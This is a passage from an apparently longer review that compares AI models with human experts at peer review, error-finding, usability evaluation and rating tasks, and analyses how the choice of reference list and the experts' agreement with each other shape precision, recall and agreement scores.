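Kim and colleagues asked experts to judge the criticisms directly. Forty-five scientists, each working on papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each paper's criticisms came from up to three of the journal's reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the manuscript as it was before review. They could open any supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for sites that might contain the published paper or its reviews.

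The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The averages were as follows:

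| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in fully positive criticisms was statistically significant.

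The comparison probably overstates how well the AI reviewers did. They were told to make at most five criticisms, include only significant ones and support each with quotations. Human reviewers had no such limit and averaged about nine criticisms, some minor. The limit seems likely to raise the *share* of criticisms that are significant, since a reviewer with only five to make has no reason to mention typos, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for AI. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. More capable models have appeared since, so the exact rates matter less here than how the unmatched criticisms compare with the matched ones.

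### How the unmatched criticisms compare

Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it found 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly counted 3.2% of the others as similar. The researchers adjusted their estimates for these errors.

On average, one AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, while another human made 25.8%. (A table in the paper gives 26.9% for the AI reviewer, a difference too small to matter.) With rates this low, many valid points will go unmatched. If three independent experts each have a 26% chance of making a particular valid point, there is a 41% chance that none of them will make it.

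About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists rated them almost as highly as the rest:

| | Unmatched AI criticisms | Matched AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Fully positive | 48.1% | 54.8% |

About half of the unmatched criticisms were correct, important and well supported, about a third were correct but minor or poorly supported, and 18% were incorrect or unclear. Unmatched criticisms were important less often than matched ones, which makes sense if several reviewers tend to notice the biggest problems. The differences in correctness and evidence were not statistically significant.

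On these figures, about 16% of all the AI criticisms were incorrect or unclear. An evaluator who treated every unmatched criticism as an error would have flagged 26% of the criticisms, been right about 18% of those flagged, and caught only 29% of the errors. Flagging the same number at random would have worked almost as well, with 16% of the flags correct and 26% of the errors caught.

The 26% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 34%. GPT-5.4 compared each AI criticism with about 25 human ones. If it wrongly matches 3.2% of pairs, a criticism with no real counterpart has about a 56% chance of at least one false match. The researchers can adjust the overall percentage for this, but they can't tell which criticisms GPT-5.4 put in the wrong group. Such mistakes would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

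The study also includes examples of all four kinds of point, although only for the last does the paper say that no other reviewer noticed the problem:

| Kind | The AI reviewer's criticism | The experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | A study of air pollution in China doesn't correct for a known bias in climate models. | The paper describes the correction and gives its equation. |
| **Bad judgement** | A particle physics paper doesn't publish everything needed to reproduce its analysis. | True, but CERN keeps this material internally and nobody expects the authors to publish it. |
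| **Triviality** | A battery paper reports efficiencies above 100% without properly quantifying the uncertainty. | Correct but not significant. Such values are a well-known quirk of the measurements. |
| **Insight** | A formula in a paper on neural networks in physics is hard to reconcile with the authors' algorithm and code. | Impressive, because checking the code takes more time than the expert usually has. |

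A program with access to the paper could catch the first of these. Catching the CERN example takes someone who knows the field. The most common criticism in the scientists' written comments was that AI reviewers didn't understand a field's norms (54 of 260).

### How often the raters agreed

The scientists' ratings are themselves judgements, so a second scientist independently rated all 908 criticisms of 27 papers. The two raters agreed on correctness for 85.8% of the criticisms. They agreed on evidence for 88.0% of those that reached that question, but on significance for only 59.9%.

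The agreement on correctness is less impressive than it sounds, because most criticisms were correct. Both raters called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they disagreed about the other 129. F1 is therefore 0.92 for "correct" but only 0.36 for "incorrect", and kappa is 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one label being much more common, and it gives 0.82. AC1 summarises the raters' overall agreement reasonably well, but identifying which unmatched points are wrong requires agreement on "incorrect", and that agreement was poor. The individual judgements behind the 18% error rate among unmatched criticisms would therefore be hard to defend.

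### A benchmark with a different kind of precision

Kim and colleagues used their data to build *PeerReview Bench*, a benchmark covering 78 of the papers. It doesn't penalise a model for unmatched points, because it calculates precision without using the human reviews:

- **Recall** is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also made.
- **Precision** is the share of the AI reviewer's criticisms that another model, the "meta-reviewer", considers fully positive, whether or not a human made them.

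A good new objection like point 9 would raise this kind of precision. But, as with DeCE, an F1 that combines it with recall doesn't measure agreement. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8%, a recall of 26.6% and an F1 of 41.4%. Much of the shortfall in recall comes from the limit of five criticisms, since each paper's reference contained ten on average. Raising the limit to 15 increased recall to 42.3% and F1 to 58.6%, and precision rose slightly.

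The paper's description of the benchmark differs from its results in two ways. According to the paper, F1 is calculated for each paper and then averaged, but the published scores are the harmonic means of average precision and average recall. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 75.5% and 38.4%, and the harmonic mean of those is its published F1 of 50.9%. The paper also states that a human criticism entered the reference only if both scientists rated it fully positive. Only 27 papers had two raters, so for most papers the reference must depend on one person's ratings.

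A bigger concern is that the meta-reviewer seems too lenient. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, whereas the scientists had given that rating to 60.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75.5% and 53.1%. The benchmark used new reviews and four fewer papers, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. When tested as a meta-reviewer, GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. AI reviewers wrote ten of those 13, and Kim and colleagues suggest that precise technical language made them persuasive.

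### Why it matters that AI reviewers agree with each other

One might hope to check an unmatched point by asking other models. If three models all make it, perhaps the experts just overlooked it. But models' agreement is weak evidence because they resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs were similar, against 3.4% for two human reviewers. (The paper's introduction gives the human figure as 3.1%, which leaves out pairs that also cite the same evidence.)

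These percentages are much lower than the 25.8% of a human's criticisms that another human also made, because they count pairs. A criticism that matches one of nine on another reviewer's list forms one similar pair and eight dissimilar ones. Longer lists therefore lower the percentage, and human lists were about twice as long as AI lists. Adjusting for average list length gives each AI criticism about 0.9 similar criticisms on another AI reviewer's list, and each human criticism about 0.3 on another human's. The real gap is probably closer to threefold than sixfold.

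The overlap means that authors get fewer distinct criticisms from a panel of AI reviewers. On the 53 papers with complete data, panels of three human reviewers made an average of 11.5 criticisms per paper that only one panel member raised, while panels of three AI reviewers made 3.1. The averages fell to 3.9 and 1.8 when counting only those that were also fully positive. Panels of two humans and one AI also averaged 3.9, so replacing one human with an AI did not reduce the number of fully positive criticisms that only one member raised.

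The overlap also means that three models making the same unmatched point aren't giving three independent opinions. They may all have noticed a real problem, or they may all be applying the same inappropriate standard, as with the CERN paper. Models acting as meta-reviewers also agreed with each other on the significance of 85% to 89% of criticisms, but with the scientists on only 54% to 65%.

### Mistakes in code that human reviewers missed

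Experts can also miss a point because they didn't look where the model did. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The projects used statistical models to infer a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, from incomplete data. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their comments, added his own and combined them into one review. Four AI reviewers, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects.

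Another group of AI agents sorted the AI reviewers' findings by whether they were major or minor and whether the human review included them:

| | In the human review | Not in the human review |
|---|---|---|
| **Major AI findings** | 469 | 1,528 |
| **Minor AI findings** | 278 | 1,813 |

The human reviews contained only 23% of the major findings and 18% of all findings. If unmatched meant wrong, 82% of what the AI reviewers wrote would be wrong. (The totals count a problem up to four times if several AI reviewers found it.)

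Many of the unmatched findings concerned code, which the students could read but often didn't check closely. One project modelled a disease whose survivors gradually lose their immunity. The number of people losing immunity should have depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four AI reviewers noticed this, but the human review didn't mention it. Lee and colleagues confirmed the mistake.

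Some other unmatched findings were less sound. All four AI reviewers correctly objected that one project had used a rough approximation in place of the statistical method it named, but Lee and colleagues thought the reviewers exaggerated how serious this was. In another project, one AI reviewer rejected a comparison between models for reasons that Lee and colleagues considered incorrect. Lee and colleagues checked only selected cases, so the study doesn't show how many of the 1,528 major findings were right.

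Some unmatched findings were also near matches. In one project, the human review suggested that the model's noise was "a misfit", while the AI reviewers identified a coding mistake that could have caused the problem. The sorting agent treated these as separate points. Lee and colleagues checked 231 of its matches and found 7.4% incorrect, but they did not report how often it missed a match.

The human reviewers also found 271 problems that all four AI reviewers missed, mostly in the interpretation of results, the argument and the presentation. The two groups seem to have been good at finding different kinds of problems, so one group's failure to raise a point is weak evidence that the other was wrong to raise it.

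### Even factual errors go unnoticed

The students' reviews mixed facts and judgements. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied the more factual task of finding errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They divided 541 answers into sections. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers marked the sections they thought contained errors, and GPT-5 did the same. Doctors and professional fact-checkers then ruled separately on 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. This kind of ruling is called *adjudication*.

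GPT-5's apparent accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the reference included the rulings:

| Reference | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on which all the original annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus the doctors' rulings | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' rulings | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5 had flagged the same sections in all three cases. The first reference contained only six errors, so nearly everything GPT-5 flagged looked like a false alarm. After adjudication, most of the flags turned out to be justified. The original annotators had each found only about 20% of the errors. If three annotators each have an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, all three will miss it about half the time.

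Cecil and Freedman found the same pattern in *MedExpert*, a set of medical answers that other researchers had annotated. GPT-5 flagged sections that the original annotators hadn't, and doctors judged 78% of these to contain an error. Some of these errors were minor or outside what the annotators had been looking for, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis.

The 90% is probably somewhat too high, because adjudicators ruled on the flags from that particular run of GPT-5. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, its median precision against the doctors' reference was 82%. Some of its new flags may have been correct, but nobody had ruled on them. As in the FDA's example, the adjudicators reviewed almost only disagreements, so any error that everyone missed stayed in the reference as a correct statement.

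The doctors who adjudicated may also have been too ready to find errors. They saw the annotators' and GPT-5's comments before making a final decision. They found an error in 65% of cases before reading the comments and in a further 20% afterwards. The comments may have pointed out real errors, or they may just have been persuasive. When two doctors ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because both said "error". At least one doctor considered 24 of these sections free of errors, but both did for only two of them.

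### Send the unmatched points to fresh experts

These studies suggest a way to handle points that no expert raised. An evaluator first calculates precision and recall against the original experts, then investigates those points in two more steps.

The first approach is to check the facts in all the model's points, including those that match an expert's. Programs can do some of this checking. The check would remove point 8 from the invented example.

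The remaining unmatched points go to experts who did not write the original reviews, because the original experts may be reluctant to admit that they missed something. The new experts read the proposal and say whether they agree with each point and how much it matters. At least two should judge every point, given how often the scientists and doctors disagreed. A model is a poor substitute for these experts if it shares the reviewer's habits.

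The fresh experts shouldn't know where a point came from. Removing the label "AI" isn't enough, because a criticism with three quotations and a long explanation is easy to recognise. An editor can rewrite every point in the same plain style without changing its meaning. The evaluator can then mix in three other kinds of point:

- points that only one of the original experts made, such as points 4, 6 and 7 in the example
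- points that both the model and an expert made
- a few points that the evaluator knows to be wrong

The experts' own unmatched points provide a baseline. If the fresh experts accept only half of the model's unmatched points, that is still a good result when they also accept only half of the points that just one expert made. The deliberately wrong points show whether the fresh experts accept whatever they are given.

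If a long review contains too many unmatched points for experts to read, they can judge a random sample. If they accept 50 out of 100 sampled points, the estimated acceptance rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The evaluator should report the fresh experts' verdicts alongside the original precision, not use them to correct it. As in the FDA's example, such a correction could only raise the score. For the invented example, assuming that the fresh experts accept point 9, the report would look like this:

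| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision against points that any original expert made | 3 of 5 |
| Recall of points that any original expert made | 3 of 7 |
| Points that state something false | 1 of 5 |
| Unmatched points that passed the fact check | 1 of 2 |
| Of those, points that fresh experts accepted | 1 of 1 |

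## What have comparisons found in other kinds of expert work?

Researchers have also compared models with usability specialists, communication experts, business reviewers, dietitians and psychologists. Most of these studies are much smaller than the ones on peer review. Nearly all the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The studies are more useful for showing how much a result depends on the experts, the question and the reference.

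### Usability experts list different problems

Companies often ask specialists to look through a website or app for features that will confuse people. In a *heuristic evaluation*, a specialist checks each screen against a short list of design principles, usually Jakob Nielsen's ten, which include keeping users informed about what the system is doing. The specialist then produces a list of points, much like a proposal review.

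Two specialists who examine the same product usually produce different lists of usability problems, which researchers call the *evaluator effect*. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies and found it among beginners and experienced evaluators, for cosmetic and severe problems, and on simple and complex systems. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* explains that they ruled out kappa and used the Jaccard coefficient under another name. Agreement ranged from 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. That range is equivalent to an F1 between 0.10 and 0.79.

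Experts can report different problems even when they look at the same evidence. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. Together they found 93 problems, but all four noticed only 20% of them, and 46% were noticed by only one evaluator. These figures imply that between 20% and 24% of the evaluators' reports were of problems no other evaluator had noticed. A model scored against the combined findings of three evaluators would therefore need a precision of only about 0.78 to match the fourth.

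### GPT-4o against three experts

Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on a Brazilian website of maps and charts about mining. Three experts had evaluated the site together for an earlier study and listed 66 problems. GPT-4o received 20 screenshots, and the researchers cut its list down in stages:

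| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Listed by GPT-4o | 111 |
| After merging duplicates | 68 |
| After removing 27 "false positives" | 41 |
| Matching a problem on the experts' list | 14 |

Recall was 14/66, or 21%. Precision is 34% if one counts only the 41 problems that survived, and 21% if the false positives stay in. (The study gives the false positives as 24.3% of GPT-4o's problems, but that counts duplicates. They were 40% of the distinct ones.)

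In 15 of the 27 false positives, the researchers disagreed with GPT-4o, sometimes because the problem wasn't there and sometimes over a matter of taste, such as whether a chart's legend was too small. In nine, GPT-4o had assumed something that a screenshot can't show, such as that a confirmation message was missing, and the message appeared when the researchers tried the site. The other three were too vague to check. Removing all 27 raises precision partly by discarding differences of opinion.

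The matching seems to have been loose. For example, GPT-4o's "dense side menu without clear organization" counted as a match for the experts' complaint that the filters by region and state made no sense. A stricter matching rule would have lowered the 21%.

Even so, 21% may be less of a failure than it sounds, because human evaluators can also differ widely. GPT-4o listed 41 problems and the experts listed 66, and the problems on both lists made up 15% of all the problems found (the Jaccard score). MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts average agreement between evaluators at about 17% when few of their working conditions are controlled. The comparison is rough because three experts made their list together, so the study cannot show how well they would have agreed if they had worked separately.

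### When the master list includes the model's own points

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) seems to have found the opposite. In tests during 2024, GPT-4 found 73% of the usability problems in a property rental app and 77% of those in a language-learning app. Five experienced freelancers together found 57% and 63%, and one freelancer alone found about 18%.

Much of the contrast comes from the reference. Zhong and colleagues combined everything found by the freelancers, by five trained research assistants and by GPT-4 itself, then removed whatever they judged not to be a real problem. A valid problem that only GPT-4 noticed therefore raised GPT-4's recall and lowered everyone else's. Applying the same rule to the mining website shows how much this matters:

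| Reference for the mining website | GPT-4o's recall | Experts' recall |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' 66 problems | 21% | 100% |
| Those 66 plus the 27 valid ones that only GPT-4o found | 44% | 71% |

The second row comes closer to ordinary recall, but only if the researchers were right about which problems were valid.

The reference doesn't explain everything, though. In the rental app, GPT-4 found 97 of the 133 valid problems and the freelancers found 76, so they must have found at least 40 of the same ones. That is at least 53% of the freelancers' problems, and the same calculation gives at least 63% for the language app. One reason may be that the freelancers also worked from screenshots, so they could only report problems that GPT-4 also had a chance to see. GPT-4 was also prompted to find at least two problems for each of the ten principles in each of four tasks, or at least 80 per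 app.

That minimum probably lowered GPT-4's precision. The researchers judged that about a third of its distinct points (95 of 279) were not problems, compared with 6% of the freelancers'. For example, GPT-4 criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it were part of the app. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found slightly under 60% of the valid problems, and nearly half of their points were not problems. The freelancers also found 11 of the 13 problems that spanned several screens, compared with six for GPT-4.

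The freelancers probably weren't doing their best work. They received $30 each and found fewer problems as they went through the tasks.

### One expert as the baseline

Comparing a model with five people as a group gives little evidence about whether it could replace one of them. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with individual designers. Twelve designers looked for problems in 12 app designs, with six designers reviewing each design. GPT-4, which could not yet take images as input, received a text description of each layout.

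| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| **Average designer** | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The F1 scores are almost equal, but GPT-4 found slightly more problems and was wrong far more often. Its precision equals the share of its suggestions that the researchers themselves judged helpful (38 of 63). Its recall of 0.38 would fit a reference list of 100 problems. The designers found 91, so the list apparently also includes some of GPT-4's own suggestions.

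The precision could easily have been different with other judges. When three designers rated GPT-4's suggestions for a larger set of 51 designs, they judged 52% of the suggestions accurate on average, but they agreed little with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.11.

### A score of 80% that no model could have missed

In *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify which parts of a product need attention first. Two experts and six models from 2024 and 2025 assessed tasks on a learning platform, such as creating a quiz. The researchers then counted how many of the five tasks each model ranked as most problematic were also in an expert's top five.

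Under Nielsen's principles, every model's top five tasks included four of the second expert's top five, an overlap of 80%. However, the published figures imply that this expert assessed only six tasks. Any two selections of five tasks from the same six share at least four, so 80% is the lowest possible score.

The first expert seems to have assessed nine tasks, for which random selections would overlap by 56% on average. The models averaged 50% with Nielsen's principles and 77% with a *cognitive walkthrough*, in which the evaluator checks whether a user could complete each step. This is some evidence of useful ranking, but only for the walkthrough. Lubos and colleagues could not measure how well the experts agreed with each other, because the experts took different paths through the platform.

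### Empathy ratings: models are reliable where experts are

Researchers can compare ratings without matching points, which makes it easier to cover many questions at once. Kumar and colleagues asked their experts 21 questions, drawn from four frameworks, about supportive conversations. They also collected ratings from crowd workers and three models released in 2024 and 2025, and based their main analysis on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

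The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts. (The study's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its table supports 0.33.) The medians conceal large differences between questions:

| Did the person offering support... | Experts with each other | Gemini with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 |
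| explore the other person's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| encourage the other person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| communicate an understanding of the other person? | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| write in a way that was easy to understand? | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Across all 21 questions, the experts' reliability and Gemini's had a correlation of 0.67. For crowd workers, the figure was only 0.17.

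Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by how visible the evidence is. Advice and follow-up questions appear in the text, but judging whether someone has shown understanding requires a guess about intentions and feelings, and experts guess differently. The pattern also has a statistical explanation. If the experts' ratings of a question are partly random, nobody can agree with them consistently, so Gemini's kappa would fall along with the experts' even if Gemini judged every conversation perfectly. Neither explanation fits the question about dismissing emotions well, since the experts agreed moderately with each other and Gemini hardly agreed with them at all.

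The figures of 0.60 and 0.58 don't show that Gemini is as good as an expert, because Gemini's ratings were compared with the median of three experts, while each expert's were compared with one other person's. A median, like a majority vote, is easier to agree with than one person. The experts also had little joint training, and Kumar and colleagues expect that clearer rules could have increased the experts' agreement.

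For one framework, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of its nine questions, their ratings were closer to the crowd workers' (median kappa 0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). This may be because crowd workers and people receiving support both rate generously, or because experts in empathic communication judge something other than whether a person felt understood.

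### Business proposals and the limits of stated criteria

Lin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, imitate particular experts. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The model's score counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expert's.

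Without any adaptation, the model matched one expert on 2% of scores and another on 34%. Lin and colleagues then tried three ways of adapting it to each expert. They put a few of the expert's scores in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on those scores, or used *model editing*, which changes a small part of a model's internal weights to give it a particular piece of knowledge. The averages over the nine experts were as follows:

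| Method | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16% |
| Examples in the prompt | 27% |
| Model editing, with the expert's background | 29% |
| Fine-tuning | 33% |

The experts explained their scoring criteria in a questionnaire. Surprisingly, adding these criteria to the model editing lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one. Adding their reasoning on example proposals also lowered accuracy for seven.

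Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement is partly *tacit*, or based on knowledge that experts can't fully put into words. This is plausible. The experts' written rules may describe how they think they should score proposals, especially since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring.

The experiment is weak evidence for it, though, because a small model may fail to benefit from extra text even when the text is informative. Also, researchers developed model editing for single facts, such as the name of a capital city, and a page of scoring rules is a very different kind of input. The natural test would be to give a strong model the criteria as instructions and see whether its scores were closer to those of the expert who wrote them than to the other experts' scores.

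Another problem with the exact-match measure is that a model that always scored one point too high would rank every proposal correctly and still get 0%. Something like this probably happened here. Average accuracy was 4% for innovativeness, while random guesses on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time. A model can only do that much worse than chance if its scores are consistently off, for example too high. Subtracting a point from each score might then improve accuracy more than any account of the expert's reasoning.

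Accuracy was 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, and below 10% for innovativeness, competitive advantage and the need for the product. Lin and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the first three are easier to judge from the proposal's text. Market size casts doubt on this explanation, because they elsewhere list it among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge, yet it had the second-highest accuracy.

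The only human baseline comes from the small test in which experts repeated 37.5% of their own earlier scores. If that figure is roughly right, the fine-tuned model's 33% is close to the best achievable on an exact-match measure.

### Dietitians and psychologists

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each group judged answers to 25 questions from its own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

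| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with GPT-4, without that instruction | 64% | 60% |
| Lay people with GPT-4, without that instruction | 80% | 80% |

Two judges who decided by coin toss would agree half the time, so the gap is larger than it looks. Corrected for chance agreement, agreement in dietetics is 0.50 between experts and 0.36 between experts and GPT-4.

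However, the evidence for the gap is weak. GPT-4's figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. In that case, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on only one question in each field, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian rejected an answer because it did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. Psychologists disliked long answers that might overwhelm a patient or encourage self-diagnosis. GPT-4 often missed such risks and tended to treat more detail as an improvement.

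Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts because developers had trained it mainly on lay people's preferences. In the empathy study, the model was much closer to experts than crowd workers were. The two studies used models of different ages, but they also asked different kinds of questions. Kumar and colleagues asked about specific behaviour, whereas "Which response is better overall?" leaves the judge to decide what matters. A model may need to be told what experts look for before it can judge as they do.

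### Benchmarks of professional work

OpenAI published two benchmarks in 2025 that report both how well automatic graders agree with professionals and how well professionals agree with each other. One of them, GDPval, covers work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Professionals compared a model's work with another professional's without knowing which was which. They agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 66%.

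HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with checklists written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 grades whether an answer meets each checklist item. On a subset of items that physicians had also judged, its grades agreed with theirs better than the average physician's did in five of the seven themes. This grading task is narrower than GDPval's because a physician has already decided what a good answer should contain.

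### Judges do best where people agree

An average also doesn't show how well a judge does on cases where people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a set of conversations by professional scriptwriters. Five hired annotators compared a model's next line with the writer's, rated how similar the two were in content and style, and said whether the model's line was a reasonable reply. The annotators were not experts in the subjects discussed, but deciding whether two texts convey the same content is much like deciding whether two points match.

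All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items, and kappa averaged 0.33. Subasic and colleagues took the most common human rating as the right answer and measured how often an LLM judge gave it:

| Annotators who agreed | Annotators giving the most common rating | Judge rating from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
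| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judges were most accurate when people agreed, as in the empathy study. But as agreement rose, the judge using the five-point scale fell further behind people, from 13 percentage points in the first row to 37 in the last. (The human figures are inflated, because each person's own rating helps to decide which is the most common.) Human disagreement explains only part of this judge's errors, because the judge gave a different rating on over a third of the items that all five people had rated identically.

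Testing a judge only on unanimous items will give a misleadingly high score, because such items are often easy. In UPHELD, people agreed most about replies chosen at random and replies that only reworded the writer's line. A yes-or-no judge with 93% accuracy on these easy items could be much less reliable on the borderline pairs that determine a model's precision and recall.

### The fields side by side

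| Study | Model and year of test or study | People compared | Agreement between people | Agreement with the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, Duan and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | 12 designers | F1 0.48 | F1 0.47 | Reference apparently includes the model's own points |
| Usability, Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | 5 freelancers per app | One finds about 18% of the master list | Finds 73% and 77% of it | Reference includes the model's own points |
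| Usability, Guerino and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | 3 experts | Not measured | Recall 21% | Model saw only screenshots |
| Usability, Lubos and colleagues | Six models, 2025 | 2 experts | Not measured | 50% and 77% of the first expert's top five | Very few tasks to rank |
| Empathy, Kumar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 3 experts | Kappa 0.58 | Kappa 0.60 | Model scored against a median, experts against each other |
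| Business proposals, Lin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | 9 experts | Not reported | Exact match 2% to 34% before adaptation | Small model, exact-match measure |
| Dietetics and mental health, Szymanski and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | 10 experts per field | 75% and 72% | 68% and 64% | Only 25 questions per field |
| Conversation, Subasic and colleagues | LLM judges, 2026 | 5 annotators per item | Kappa 0.33 | 76% to 93% for the yes-or-no judge | Annotators were not subject experts |

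When a study reports comparable figures for people, the model's results are usually close to theirs or slightly below. This was true of GPT-4 on app designs and of GDPval's grader, which did entirely different work. In the usability studies by Duan and Zhong, both versions of GPT-4 found more problems than a typical person but also raised more false alarms.

Models also tend to agree with experts most when the evidence is directly available in the material they are judging. They can identify a crowded screen or a missing follow-up question, but have difficulty with a problem spread over several screens or with how an answer would affect an anxious patient. The CERN criticism in peer review was a similar failure, because the model had interpreted the paper correctly but lacked information about what physicists expect of each other.

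The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of model. Adding GPT-4o's own valid points to the reference doubled its recall on the mining website. By comparison, the best and worst models that Zhong and colleagues tested differed by at most 20 percentage points. Three of the eight studies in the table have no measure of how well the experts agreed with each other.
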